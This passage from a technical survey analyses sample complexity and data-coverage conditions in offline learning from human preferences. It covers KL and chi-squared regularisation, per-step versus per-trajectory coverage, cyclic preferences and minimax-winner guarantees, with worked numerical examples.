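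DPO still does badly under the regularised objective. In the earlier four-response example, where DPO gives the bad response 48% of the time, its regularised loss is 0.47, while the best possible $J_\beta$ is only 0.51. Fast rates without pessimism exist for comparisons, but the one that Ji and colleagues list, from Wu et al. (2025), has a factor of $e^{1/\beta}/\beta$. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ this factor exceeds $n$, so the bound is vacuous. When $\beta$ is below $1/\log n$, the KL penalty also stops keeping a policy away from responses too rare to appear in the data.

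If the goal is instead reward minus $\beta D_{\chi^2}$, Zhao and colleagues prove that about $\log|\mathcal{R}|/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples are enough, whether the data are scores or comparisons. The bound has no concentrability coefficient, and the method needs no pessimistic estimate. In their simulations with 100 actions and linear rewards, datasets with different coverage gave clearly different losses under the KL goal, but nearly the same loss under the chi-squared goal once there were many samples.

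Coverage matters again when the goal is true reward. A comparator with average coefficient $C_1^\pi$ has a chi-squared penalty of $\beta(C_1^\pi - 1)/2$, so keeping this to at most $\varepsilon/2$ requires $\beta \le \varepsilon/(C_1^\pi - 1)$. The sample requirement then grows with $(C_1^\pi - 1)/\varepsilon^2$. This matches the scaling of χPO with a well-tuned $\beta$, and in both cases choosing $\beta$ requires knowing the coefficient.

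### Extension to Q-learning

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends the fast rate to sequential problems with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. The learner observes a reward at every step, so the results do not cover learning from comparisons. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the future reward of each action in each state and updates it one recorded transition at a time. Hao and colleagues replace the usual maximum over actions in this update with the regularised value $F$.

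Let $C^\star_\beta$ be the largest ratio, over steps, states and actions, of the regularised optimum's occupancy to the data's. Learning without pessimism needs on the order of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta} H^8 SAC^\star_\beta/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples. An uncertainty penalty reduces this to $H^7 SAC^\star_\beta/(\beta\varepsilon)$. For ten steps and $\beta = 1$, the exponential factor that pessimism removes is about $10^{48}$. Setting $\beta$ to about $H^2$ would also control this factor, but Hao and colleagues warn that the regularised optimum then approaches the reference policy, which may already be accurate enough without any data.

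They also allow a reference policy other than the one that collected the data, and then $C^\star_\beta$ can be infinite. The regularised optimum gives some probability to every action that the reference policy might take, so the data must include all of those actions in every state that the optimum visits. The same holds for a single decision. If a language model is the reference and gives every possible response some small probability, data from a different source must also have a chance of containing every response, so single-policy coverage of the regularised optimum is a demanding condition.

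## Coverage of whole trajectories and of single steps

The fast rates for Q-learning depend on coverage of single steps, which suits a learner that observes a reward at every step. When people compare trajectories, however, each label applies to whole sequences of steps. A dataset can contain every step of a good trajectory without containing the trajectory itself, and whether such data are enough depends on how the recorded choices at different steps are related.

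### Two density ratios

Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. Dividing each by the corresponding probability under the data distribution $\mu$ gives a density ratio. The per-step coefficient $C_{\text{st}}^\pi$ is the largest density ratio over all steps, states and actions, and the per-trajectory coefficient $C_{\text{TR}}^\pi$ is the largest over all whole trajectories.

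The probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, so $C_{\text{st}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{TR}}$. It can be far smaller. If a policy generated the data, the transition probabilities cancel in the trajectory ratio and leave a product of $H$ action ratios. Suppose this policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, the actions do not affect the state, and $\pi$ always takes the first action. Then $C_{\text{st}} = 2$ and $C_{\text{TR}} = 2^{20}$, about a million. In general, an action ratio of $C$ at every step gives a trajectory ratio of $C^H$. Zhan and colleagues state this gap as a proposition, although the example in their proof makes $C_{\text{TR}}$ infinite.

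The trajectory and single-step coefficients can differ only when different histories lead to the same state. When a language model writes one token at a time, the state is everything written so far. The last state and action therefore contain the whole response, and the two coefficients are equal, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* The distinction matters in problems such as robot control, where many paths pass through the same position.

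### Two reward functions with the same totals

Offline methods can work with per-step coverage when rewards are visible at every step. Zhan and colleagues proved that the same coverage may not be enough when the feedback consists of trajectory comparisons, even if a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards.

The example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and only the last two steps can have nonzero rewards. With $C_{\text{st}} = 2$, the data contain two equally common trajectories. One takes $b$ at the second-to-last step, the other takes $b$ at the last step, and each takes $a$ at all its remaining steps. At each of the last two steps, the first reward function gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the second gives 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

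| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total under the first function | Total under the second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, $a$ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, $a$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both reward functions, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two functions. Any policy's values under the two functions add up to 2, while the best possible values add up to 4, so the learner must lose at least 1, half of the best total, under one of them. Each action makes up half of the data at each of these steps, but the optimal trajectory is missing, so $C_{\text{TR}}$ is infinite. For $C_{\text{st}}$ between 1 and 2, the unavoidable loss is of the order of $C_{\text{st}} - 1$.

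Numerical scores for whole trajectories would not help either, because every score would be 1. Observing the reward at each step of a single trajectory would resolve the ambiguity.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage is not enough for learning without additional assumptions, and they suggest assumptions on the reward structure. But the rewards in their example are already sums over steps, and the assumption that resolves the example concerns the data.

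### Why data from one Markov policy avoid the problem

A Markov policy chooses each action from the current state alone, without remembering earlier actions. Ren and Xie assume that one Markov policy $\mu$ generated both trajectories in every pair, independently. Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between a pessimistic choice of reward function and a policy update, much as APPO does. Its reward class must contain the true reward, and its class of value functions must be able to represent the value updates. With preference labels, the suboptimality is then at most of the order of

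$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{st}}^{\pi^\star}}{n}},$$

apart from logarithms and constants of the preference model.

No Markov policy could have produced the data in the example above. A Markov policy would choose the last two actions independently, so all four combinations would appear. With 50/50 choices, the totals under the two reward functions would differ by 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each, and by 0 otherwise. The variance of this difference is 2, compared with 0 in the example. One pair in eight would compare $a,a$ with $b,b$, and $a,a$ would win 88% of the time under one function and 12% under the other, so a few dozen comparisons would be enough to tell the two functions apart.

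If the state recorded the previous action, a Markov policy could reproduce the example's data. But that policy would never take $a$ in the state that follows $a$, so $C_{\text{st}}$ would be infinite and the guarantee would be vacuous.

Ren and Xie's proof rests on an inequality about the error of a candidate reward. Let $g(\tau)$ be the candidate's total for a trajectory minus the true total. Then

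$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\big)^2 \;\le\; H\, C_{\text{st}}^\pi\, \text{Var}_\mu(g).$$

The comparisons keep the variance on the right small, and the left side is the error in the policy's advantage over the data.

The inequality is easiest to see when actions do not affect the state. The errors at different steps are then independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances $v_h$. At step $h$, the average error under $\pi$ differs from the average error under the data by at most $\sqrt{(C_{\text{st}}-1)\,v_h}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for pairs of responses. Summing these bounds over the $H$ steps and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives the result.

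When actions affect later states, the errors at different steps are no longer independent. The proof in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) therefore assigns to each step the change it causes in the expected total error, assuming that $\mu$ chooses the remaining actions. If $\mu$ is Markov, this expectation depends only on the current state. Each change then averages zero given the past, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances still add. In Zhan and colleagues' example, the second-to-last action determines the last one. The errors at the two steps cancel, so the variance is zero although the left side of the inequality is 4.

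The inequality also improves the earlier guarantee for FREEHAND. When the baseline is the data distribution, the denominator of $C_r$ is the square root of twice the variance, so for step-sum rewards and data from one Markov policy,

$$C_r^2 \;\le\; \frac{H\,C_{\text{st}}^{\pi^\star}}{2}.$$

In the 20-step example this is 20, whereas the bound from trajectory density ratios is about 524,000. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient therefore does not depend on trajectory coverage for this kind of data. Kang and Oh's guarantee for APPO still depends on $C_{\text{TR}}^2$, which is about a trillion in this example.

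### Data pooled from several policies

The assumption that one policy generated the data is easy to violate. In Zhan and colleagues' example, one Markov policy could always produce the first trajectory and another could always produce the second. The data from each policy would satisfy Ren and Xie's assumption, but the pooled data would not.

Between the two extremes, the number of comparisons needed depends on how often the last two actions match. Suppose $a,a$ and $b,b$ each make up a share $q/2$ of the data, and the reward class contains only the two functions. The policy that always takes $a$ then has the following coefficients.

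| Share $q$ of matching endings | $C_{\text{st}}$ | $C_{\text{TR}}$ | $C_r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent choices) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1% | 2 | 200 | 50 |
| 0 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |

The per-step coefficient $C_{\text{st}}$ is the same in every row, so it alone cannot distinguish a dataset where a few samples are enough to answer the question from one where no number of samples is enough.

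### Turning trajectory labels into step rewards

Jia and colleagues introduced the first inequality of this kind, with a factor of $H^3$ where the later version has $H$. They used it to justify a simple procedure for datasets in which each trajectory has one numerical score:

1. Split the dataset in half.
2. On the first half, choose the step rewards whose sums best match the scores, by least squares.
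3. Fill in these rewards on the second half.
4. Run any offline method that expects a reward at every step.

If total rewards are at most 1, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\text{st}}^\pi \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)/n}$. The fitted rewards for individual steps can still be wrong. For example, moving 0.1 of reward from every action at step 3 to every action at step 4 changes no trajectory's total reward, so it changes no policy's value.

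Their argument for the inequality splits a trajectory at a given state into the part before it and the part after it. Given the state, a Markov policy generates the two parts independently, so if the error in either part varied much, the error in the total would also vary, and this would show in the scores. The errors in both parts must therefore be nearly constant at every state that appears often in the data. The policy of interest visits states where the errors vary more at most $C_{\text{st}}$ times as often as they appear in the data, so the bound does not multiply ratios across steps.

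The simple procedure fixes one reward function before choosing a policy, so it requires per-step coverage of every policy in the class. Jia and colleagues reduce this requirement to coverage of a single policy by fitting a separate pessimistic reward for each policy.

The result also extends to learning from preferences, including DPO, with $C_{\text{st}}$ replacing trajectory coverage in the rate. This extension assumes deterministic transitions and requires that $|\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))|$ be at most $V/\beta$ for every policy in the class and every trajectory, where $V$ is the largest total reward. The second condition implies $C_{\text{TR}} \le e^{V/\beta}$, so the result still assumes trajectory coverage even though $C_{\text{TR}}$ does not appear in the rate.

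A developer can also obtain step rewards by running a policy onwards from any intermediate state. Jia and colleagues prove that using an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state, as the step reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Using the action's total future value instead can change it. Estimating either quantity this way requires new interaction, which the offline problem rules out.

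### What the preference constant costs

The constants that Ren and Xie's preference rate leaves out include one that depends strongly on $H$. In their model, trajectory $\tau$ beats $\tau'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(R(\tau) - R(\tau')))$, where $R$ is the total reward, at most $H$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly people respond to differences. The number of comparisons grows with $1 + 1/\alpha_C$, where

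$$\alpha_C = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\min_{|w| \le H} \frac{e^{\gamma w}}{(1+e^{\gamma w})^2}.$$

When $\gamma = 1$ and the reward range is $H$, $1/\alpha_C$ equals $2\kappa$. When $\gamma = 1/H$, people's preferences depend on the average reward per step, and $1/\alpha_C$ grows only as $H^2$.

| $H$ | $1/\alpha_C$ with $\gamma = 1$ | $1/\alpha_C$ with $\gamma = 1/H$ | $2^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 301 | 254 | 32 |
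| 10 | 44,057 | 1,017 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 970 million | 4,069 | 1.05 million |

With $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps, the constant is about 900 times larger than the trajectory ratio that the theorem avoids, so the guarantee is polynomial in the horizon only if the constant is ignored. It still improves on earlier guarantees, since FREEHAND's requirement contains $\kappa^2$ and Jia and colleagues' contains $e^{4V}$. At a range of 10, Ren and Xie's factor is 44,000, compared with 485 million for $\kappa^2$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ for $e^{4V}$. Ren and Xie save a power of $\kappa$ by converting the excess log-loss directly into an error in the reward gap, whereas Zhan and colleagues first bound the error in the predicted probabilities.

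The constant is also a worst case over all possible gaps. If each of 20 steps independently gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the gap between two trajectories has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the inverse slope at that gap is about 27. A bound based on typical pairs would be much smaller than the table suggests.

### The price of one score per trajectory

For numerical scores, Ren and Xie show that the rate $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{st}}/n}$ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Every method loses at least $H^2/(1024\sqrt n)$ on some problem with $C_{\text{st}} \le 2$, when $H$ is large and $n \ge 64H^2$.

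The problem is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each, one of which is better by a small amount $\Delta$. Actions in the data are chosen at random. Each trajectory receives a score of either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make the average score equal to the trajectory's true total reward. Switching one action changes the chance of a high score by only $\Delta/H$, so detecting the switch takes on the order of $(H/\Delta)^2$ trajectories. A learner that gets a fixed fraction of the steps wrong loses on the order of $H\Delta$. For this loss to equal $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ must be on the order of $\varepsilon/H$, which gives on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

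With rewards visible at every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor to compressing $H$ rewards into one label, but the noise in the label also matters. If the score were the sum of $H$ independent noisy step rewards, its variance would be of order $H$ instead of $H^2$, and the same calculation would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for this chain. The lower bound for single labels therefore fits records of success or failure better than detailed scores, and it does not cover preferences. When the learner collects its own data, the penalty for seeing only one label can be much larger, and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that separate this feedback from per-step rewards.

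### When every step must succeed

All of these guarantees need the total to be a sum. Ren and Xie also consider an objective that equals 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as for a proof that a single wrong step invalidates. In their example, each of $H$ steps has one right action out of two, and the data choose at random. One Markov policy generates the data and $C_{\text{st}}$ is 2, yet the expected suboptimality of any learner is, in the worst case, at least

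$$\frac14\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right).$$

Getting below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or 262,144 for 20 steps. With 100,000 trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none of them succeeded, and the learner then has almost no information about the right sequence. In a product, a good action makes no difference unless all the other actions are right too, whereas in a sum it raises the score whatever happens at the other steps, so its effect shows up on average.

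The barrier arises when successful trajectories are rare in the data. If the data policy chose the right action 95% of the time, 36% of its 20-step trajectories would succeed, and $C_{\text{TR}}$ would be 2.8 instead of a million.

For other objectives that can be computed recursively, step by step, Ren and Xie prove a polynomial guarantee that depends on two more coefficients. The first compares the squared errors in the step rewards with the squared error in the predicted outcome. In the example above, this coefficient is at least $H\,2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 steps. The second measures how much of a difference in step rewards remains after a one-step value update.

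### Comparing single actions

People can also compare two actions in the same state, which prevents errors from cancelling. In Zhan and colleagues' two-trajectory example, people comparing $a$ with $b$ at the last step would choose $a$ either 73% or 27% of the time, depending on the reward function, so a few dozen labels would identify it.

In their model for this setting, the person judges each action by $Q^\star$, the expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. The learner fits the advantages of the actions by maximum likelihood, separately for each step, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses no confidence set and no penalty. The relevant coefficient is

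$$C_{\text{act}} = \max_{h,\,A}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi^\star,\; a = \pi^\star(s),\; b \sim \text{uniform}}\big[\ell_A(s,a,b)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\ell_A(s,a,b)\big]},$$

where $\ell_A$ is the squared error of a candidate advantage function $A$ in the gap between two actions. It is at most a product of three ratios:

$$C_{\text{act}} \;\le\; \max_{h,s} \frac{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\mu_h(s)} \;\cdot\; \max_{h,s,a} \frac{\pi_h^\star(a \mid s)}{\mu_{0,h}(a \mid s)} \;\cdot\; \max_{h,s,b} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,\mu_{1,h}(b \mid s)}.$$

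The first two coefficients require data only on the optimal policy's states and actions. The third requires every available action to appear as the second action in some comparisons. With four actions, it equals 1 if the second action is chosen uniformly, 25 if the rarest action appears 1% of the time, and infinity if an action never appears. Zhan and colleagues call this requirement mild because whoever collects the data can control which actions people compare, but an offline learner cannot change a dataset that has already been collected.

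This requirement replaces pessimism, because a greedy learner may choose any action. The requirement on state coverage is weaker, because the learned policy visits the same states as the optimal policy until its first mistake.

The guarantee also requires a margin condition. Along the optimal policy's path, the probability that some action is worse than the best by less than $\alpha$ must be at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^m$ for some constants $\alpha_0$ and $m$. The suboptimality then shrinks as $n^{-m/(m+2)}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ for $m = 1$ and $n^{-1/2}$ for $m = 2$. If every other action is worse than the best by at least a fixed amount, the rate approaches $1/n$.

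The margin condition does not rule out exact ties, which can break the guarantee. Suppose two first actions are equally good and the data cover only the states that follow one of them. The learner may take the other and reach states for which it has no data, so the theorem also requires the best action to be unique.

Comparing single actions is harder for people than comparing complete trajectories. In this model, they have to predict how the task would go under optimal play after each action, while for complete trajectories they only have to judge what happened.

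## Preferences that no reward function explains

Every guarantee so far assumes that a reward function explains people's choices. This rules out cyclic preferences, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must have a higher reward than C. But *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites observations of cyclic preferences in human data, and a group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose that three people rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If one of them, chosen at random, labels each pair, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

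No reward function reproduces these win rates, and the rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal and every policy looks optimal. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and each other pair gets 10%, the fit puts A 0.56 above B, with C halfway between. A greedy learner then always gives A, which loses to C two times out of three. More labels in the same proportions do not change this.

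It is less clear how often this matters. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. This is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, since even a correct one predicts only 73% of labels when the reward gap is 1. The paper also compares two models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same comparisons. The model that read both responses together chose the better response in 94.8% of reasoning pairs, against 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model, and the two had nearly equal accuracy on other pairs. The improvement from reading the responses together does not show that the preferences are cyclic.

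### The minimax winner

Without a reward there is no "best response" in the old sense, so the theory needs a new target. Let $P^\star(a \succ b \mid x)$ be any preference probabilities, with the single requirement that $P^\star(a \succ b \mid x) + P^\star(b \succ a \mid x) = 1$. Write $P^\star(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$ to the same prompt. The minimax winner is the policy with the best win rate against its strongest challenger:

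$$\pi_{\text{MW}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{\pi' \in \Pi}\; P^\star(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This policy is also called the von Neumann winner or the Nash equilibrium policy, after the game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time.

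| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| A or B, half each | 42% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| A, B or C, a third each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In an uneven cycle, the winner gives each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each, the winner gives C two thirds of the time. The 50% guarantee also requires the class $\Pi$ to contain such mixtures. If $\Pi$ held only the three policies that each always give one response, the highest worst-case win rate in the even cycle would be 33%.

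*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the minimax winner must randomise among responses whenever no single response is preferred by a majority over each of the others, and that this becomes almost certain if people's rankings are uniformly random. Real rankings agree with one another far more than random ones do. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises reward, so the minimax objective generalises reward maximisation.

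Huang and colleagues measure a learned policy by its duality gap. With $\ell^\star(\pi, \pi') = 2P^\star(\pi \succ \pi') - 1$, which is zero for a tie,

$$\text{DG}(\hat\pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \ell^\star(\pi, \hat\pi) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \ell^\star(\hat\pi, \pi) = 2 \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \ell^\star(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

If a policy's strongest challenger wins a fraction $p$ of the time, the policy's gap is $4p - 2$. In the even cycle, the policy that always gives A has $p = 2/3$, so its gap is 2/3.

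### Covering the winner is not enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pessimistic learner needs data only on the comparator. Huang and colleagues prove that this is not enough for general preferences. Their construction has one prompt, four responses ($a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$) and two possible worlds. In both worlds, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are evenly matched with one another. The worlds differ only in how these three responses do against $d$.

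| Win rate against $d$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | A minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | always $a$ |
| World 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | always $b$ |

Let $a$ and $b$ each make up half of the data. The winner in either world has a worst-case concentrability coefficient of 2, and the learner knows that one of these two preference functions is the true one. But $d$ never appears, so every recorded comparison is a coin flip in both worlds, and the data have the same distribution. A learner that always gives $a$ is right in world 1 but loses to $d$ every time in world 2. The reverse holds for a learner that always gives $b$.

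By the theorem, any learner has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the worlds, for every sample size. A gap of 1/8 means that the best challenger beats the learner's policy 53% of the time. The construction gives a stronger bound, because any single policy's gaps in the two worlds add up to at least 1. The larger gap is therefore at least 1/2, which means that the best challenger wins at least 62.5% of the time. The policy that plays $b$ half the time and $c$ and $d$ a quarter of the time each attains this bound exactly.

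The same dataset suffices when a reward function determines the preferences. An even record between $a$ and $b$ then means that they have equal rewards, so they do equally well against $d$. If $a$ is a winner, so is $b$, and the learner can pick either without knowing anything about $d$. This inference fails for general preferences, because a response's result against one opponent does not determine its result against another. To certify a winner, the learner needs to know how it does against challengers that the winner would never produce.

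Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already found this obstacle in games where one player maximises a payoff and the other minimises it. In their two-by-two example, the data contain three of the four payoffs, and the missing one is either 0 or 1. The equilibrium is one pair of actions if the missing payoff is 0 and the opposite pair if it is 1. Huang and colleagues needed a new construction because the two players in that game have different roles, whereas in a comparison both sides choose from the same responses.

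### Coverage of the winner against every challenger

Cui and Du's remedy, unilateral concentrability, requires the data to cover every pair in which one side plays the equilibrium and the other plays anything. For two responses drawn independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, Huang and colleagues write it as

$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, x,\, a,\, b}\; \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{MW}}(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}.$$

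All-policy coverage of pairs is stronger still, because it replaces $\pi_{\text{MW}}$ with a second arbitrary policy and so also requires comparisons between any two challengers. Suppose that, for one prompt, the winning response $w$ makes up 50% of the data and the challengers $e$, $f$ and $d$ make up 30%, 19% and 1%. The coefficient for $w$ alone is 2, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is $2 \times 100 = 200$, and the all-pairs coefficient is $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$.

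With independent draws, the two conditions fail in the same cases, because both coefficients are infinite whenever some policy in $\Pi$ gives a response that the data lack. The conditions differ when developers choose the pairs. Comparing $w$ with each of the other responses satisfies unilateral coverage, even if those responses are never compared with one another. Comparing $d$ with each of the others does not, because $w$ is then never compared with $e$ or $f$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, either set of comparisons would be enough, since chains of comparisons link the responses. When no reward function explains the preferences, comparing $w$ with $d$ and $d$ with $e$ gives the learner no information about the preference between $w$ and $e$, unless the class of preference functions relates them.

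Cui and Du's algorithm is pessimistic for both players, lowering the estimated payoffs when it chooses the maximiser's strategy and raising them when it chooses the minimiser's. In a game with $H$ steps, $S$ states, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, its duality gap is at most of the order of $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}SABH^3/n}$, and it does not need to know $C_{\text{uni}}$. Cui and Du also prove that no weaker condition on coverage alone suffices for every game. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) relies on the same coverage condition when several agents learn from preferences.

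### The pessimistic equilibrium algorithm

Ye and colleagues bring pessimism to preferences directly, though for a game with a KL penalty on both sides:

$$V_\beta(\pi, \pi') = P^\star(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The algorithm fits a preference function $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood and keeps every function in the class $\mathcal{P}$ whose squared distance from $\hat P$, summed over the recorded pairs, is at most $\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)$. It then chooses the policy with the highest value under the worst remaining function and the worst opponent. If $\pi_{\text{NE}}$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game, the shortfall satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

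$$V_\beta(\pi_{\text{NE}}, \pi_{\text{NE}}) - \min_{\pi'} V_\beta(\hat\pi, \pi') \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{\text{opp}}\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

$$C_{\text{opp}} = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(\pi_{\text{NE}} \succ \pi') - \hat P(\pi_{\text{NE}} \succ \pi')\big]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(P - \hat P)^2\big]}.$$

As in the proof for FREEHAND, the learned policy's error drops out because the kept set contains the true function. The remaining error comes from judging $\pi_{\text{NE}}$ against the opponent that appears strongest against it under the pessimistic estimate. Pessimism therefore removes the learned policy from the coverage requirement, but the bound still has to allow for every possible opponent because the one that appears strongest depends on the data.

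By Jensen's inequality, $C_{\text{opp}}$ is at most the unilateral coefficient of $\pi_{\text{NE}}$, and a restricted class can make it much smaller. If $w$ is the equilibrium in the example above and errors on different pairs are unrelated, $C_{\text{opp}}$ is 100, because 1% of comparisons are between $w$ and $d$. With 1,000 candidate functions and $\delta = 0.05$, limiting the shortfall to 0.1 then takes about 3.2 million comparisons. No factor $\kappa$ appears, because the learner never converts probabilities into rewards.

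A refined bound replaces the maximum over opponents with a minimum. For each opponent $\pi'$, it adds the coverage term for the pair $(\pi_{\text{NE}}, \pi')$ to the amount by which $\pi'$ is weaker than the strongest opponent under the pessimistic estimate, then takes the smallest sum. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) also relaxes unilateral concentrability, in games with several players. The refined bound does not help with the four-response construction. If the true world is world 1, the kept set still contains the function for world 2, under which $d$ always beats $a$. Any covered opponent only ties with $a$, so choosing one adds 0.5 in win rate to the bound, ignoring the KL terms.

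Computing the policy is a separate difficulty, because the learner must search over policies, opponents and preference functions together.

### Iterative χPO and the local condition

Huang and colleagues give a version of χPO that avoids this search and keeps the unpenalised minimax winner as its goal. It works as follows:

1. Fit a preference function $\hat\ell$ by least squares, predicting 1 for each recorded winner against its loser.
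2. In round $t$, draw an opponent response $b_t$ to each prompt from the current policy $\pi^t$, and use $\hat\ell(x,a,b_t)$ as the reward of each response $a$.
3. Choose the next policy to maximise this reward minus the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty, minus a further penalty for moving away from $\pi^t$. A least-squares fit on $m$ unlabelled pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does this.
4. After $T$ rounds, output an even mixture of all the policies.

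The policy plays against itself, and the chi-squared penalty keeps each round's policy near the data. Let $\Pi_M$ be the policies whose chi-squared divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $M$ on every prompt. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{DG}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \min_{M \ge 1}\left\{\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_M}\ell^\star(\pi,\hat\pi) + M\big(\varepsilon_n + V\varepsilon_m\big)\right\}.$$

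Here $\varepsilon_n = \log(|\Pi||\mathcal{L}|/\delta)/\sqrt n$ is the error from the comparisons, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the class of preference functions. The error from the unlabelled pairs is $\varepsilon_m = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\sqrt m$, and $V$ bounds the implicit rewards. The first difference is what the learner loses by considering only challengers close to the data. It is small if some well-covered challenger does nearly as well against $\hat\pi$ as the strongest one.

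Take the example with $w$, $e$, $f$ and $d$ again, and suppose that $d$ beats the learned policy 80% of the time and $e$ beats it 75% of the time. Covering $d$ takes $M = 49.5$. Covering $e$ takes only $M \approx 1.2$ and adds at most 0.1 to the bound. Since the comparisons needed grow with $M^2$, removing that 0.1 costs about 1,800 times as much data. (Huang and colleagues write that the number grows with $M$ itself, but their theorem gives the square.)

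| Condition | What people must have compared | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy coverage of pairs | every response with every other | 10,000 |
| Unilateral concentrability | the winner with every challenger | 200 |
| $C_{\text{opp}}$ | the same, up to what the class can infer | 100 |
| Local condition | enough to include one nearly strongest challenger | 1.2 to 49.5 |

The local condition depends on the preferences as well as the data, so it does not contradict Cui and Du's result that unilateral coverage is necessary. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because it involves the true win rates of challengers against a policy that does not exist yet.

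The bound $V$ is also stricter than it looks, because the theorem sets the step size to $1/T$, which multiplies differences between policies by $T$. With $n = m = 10{,}000$ and $V = 2$, the smallest value allowed, there are 2,000 rounds. If the class contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, every other policy in it must then have density ratios within about 2% of 1. A useful class needs a much larger $V$, and the number of unlabelled pairs needed to offset it grows with $V^2$.

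### A KL penalty changes the question

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that single-policy coverage is enough for general preferences, with on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons and no pessimism. It seeks the equilibrium of the same penalised game that Ye and colleagues study. Opponents are also penalised for leaving the reference policy, so the earlier limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ on density ratios applies to every policy that can be an equilibrium. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every opponent that matters, although the limit is very large when $\beta$ is small. The advantage may not carry over to sequential games, where *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) still relies on a unilateral coefficient.

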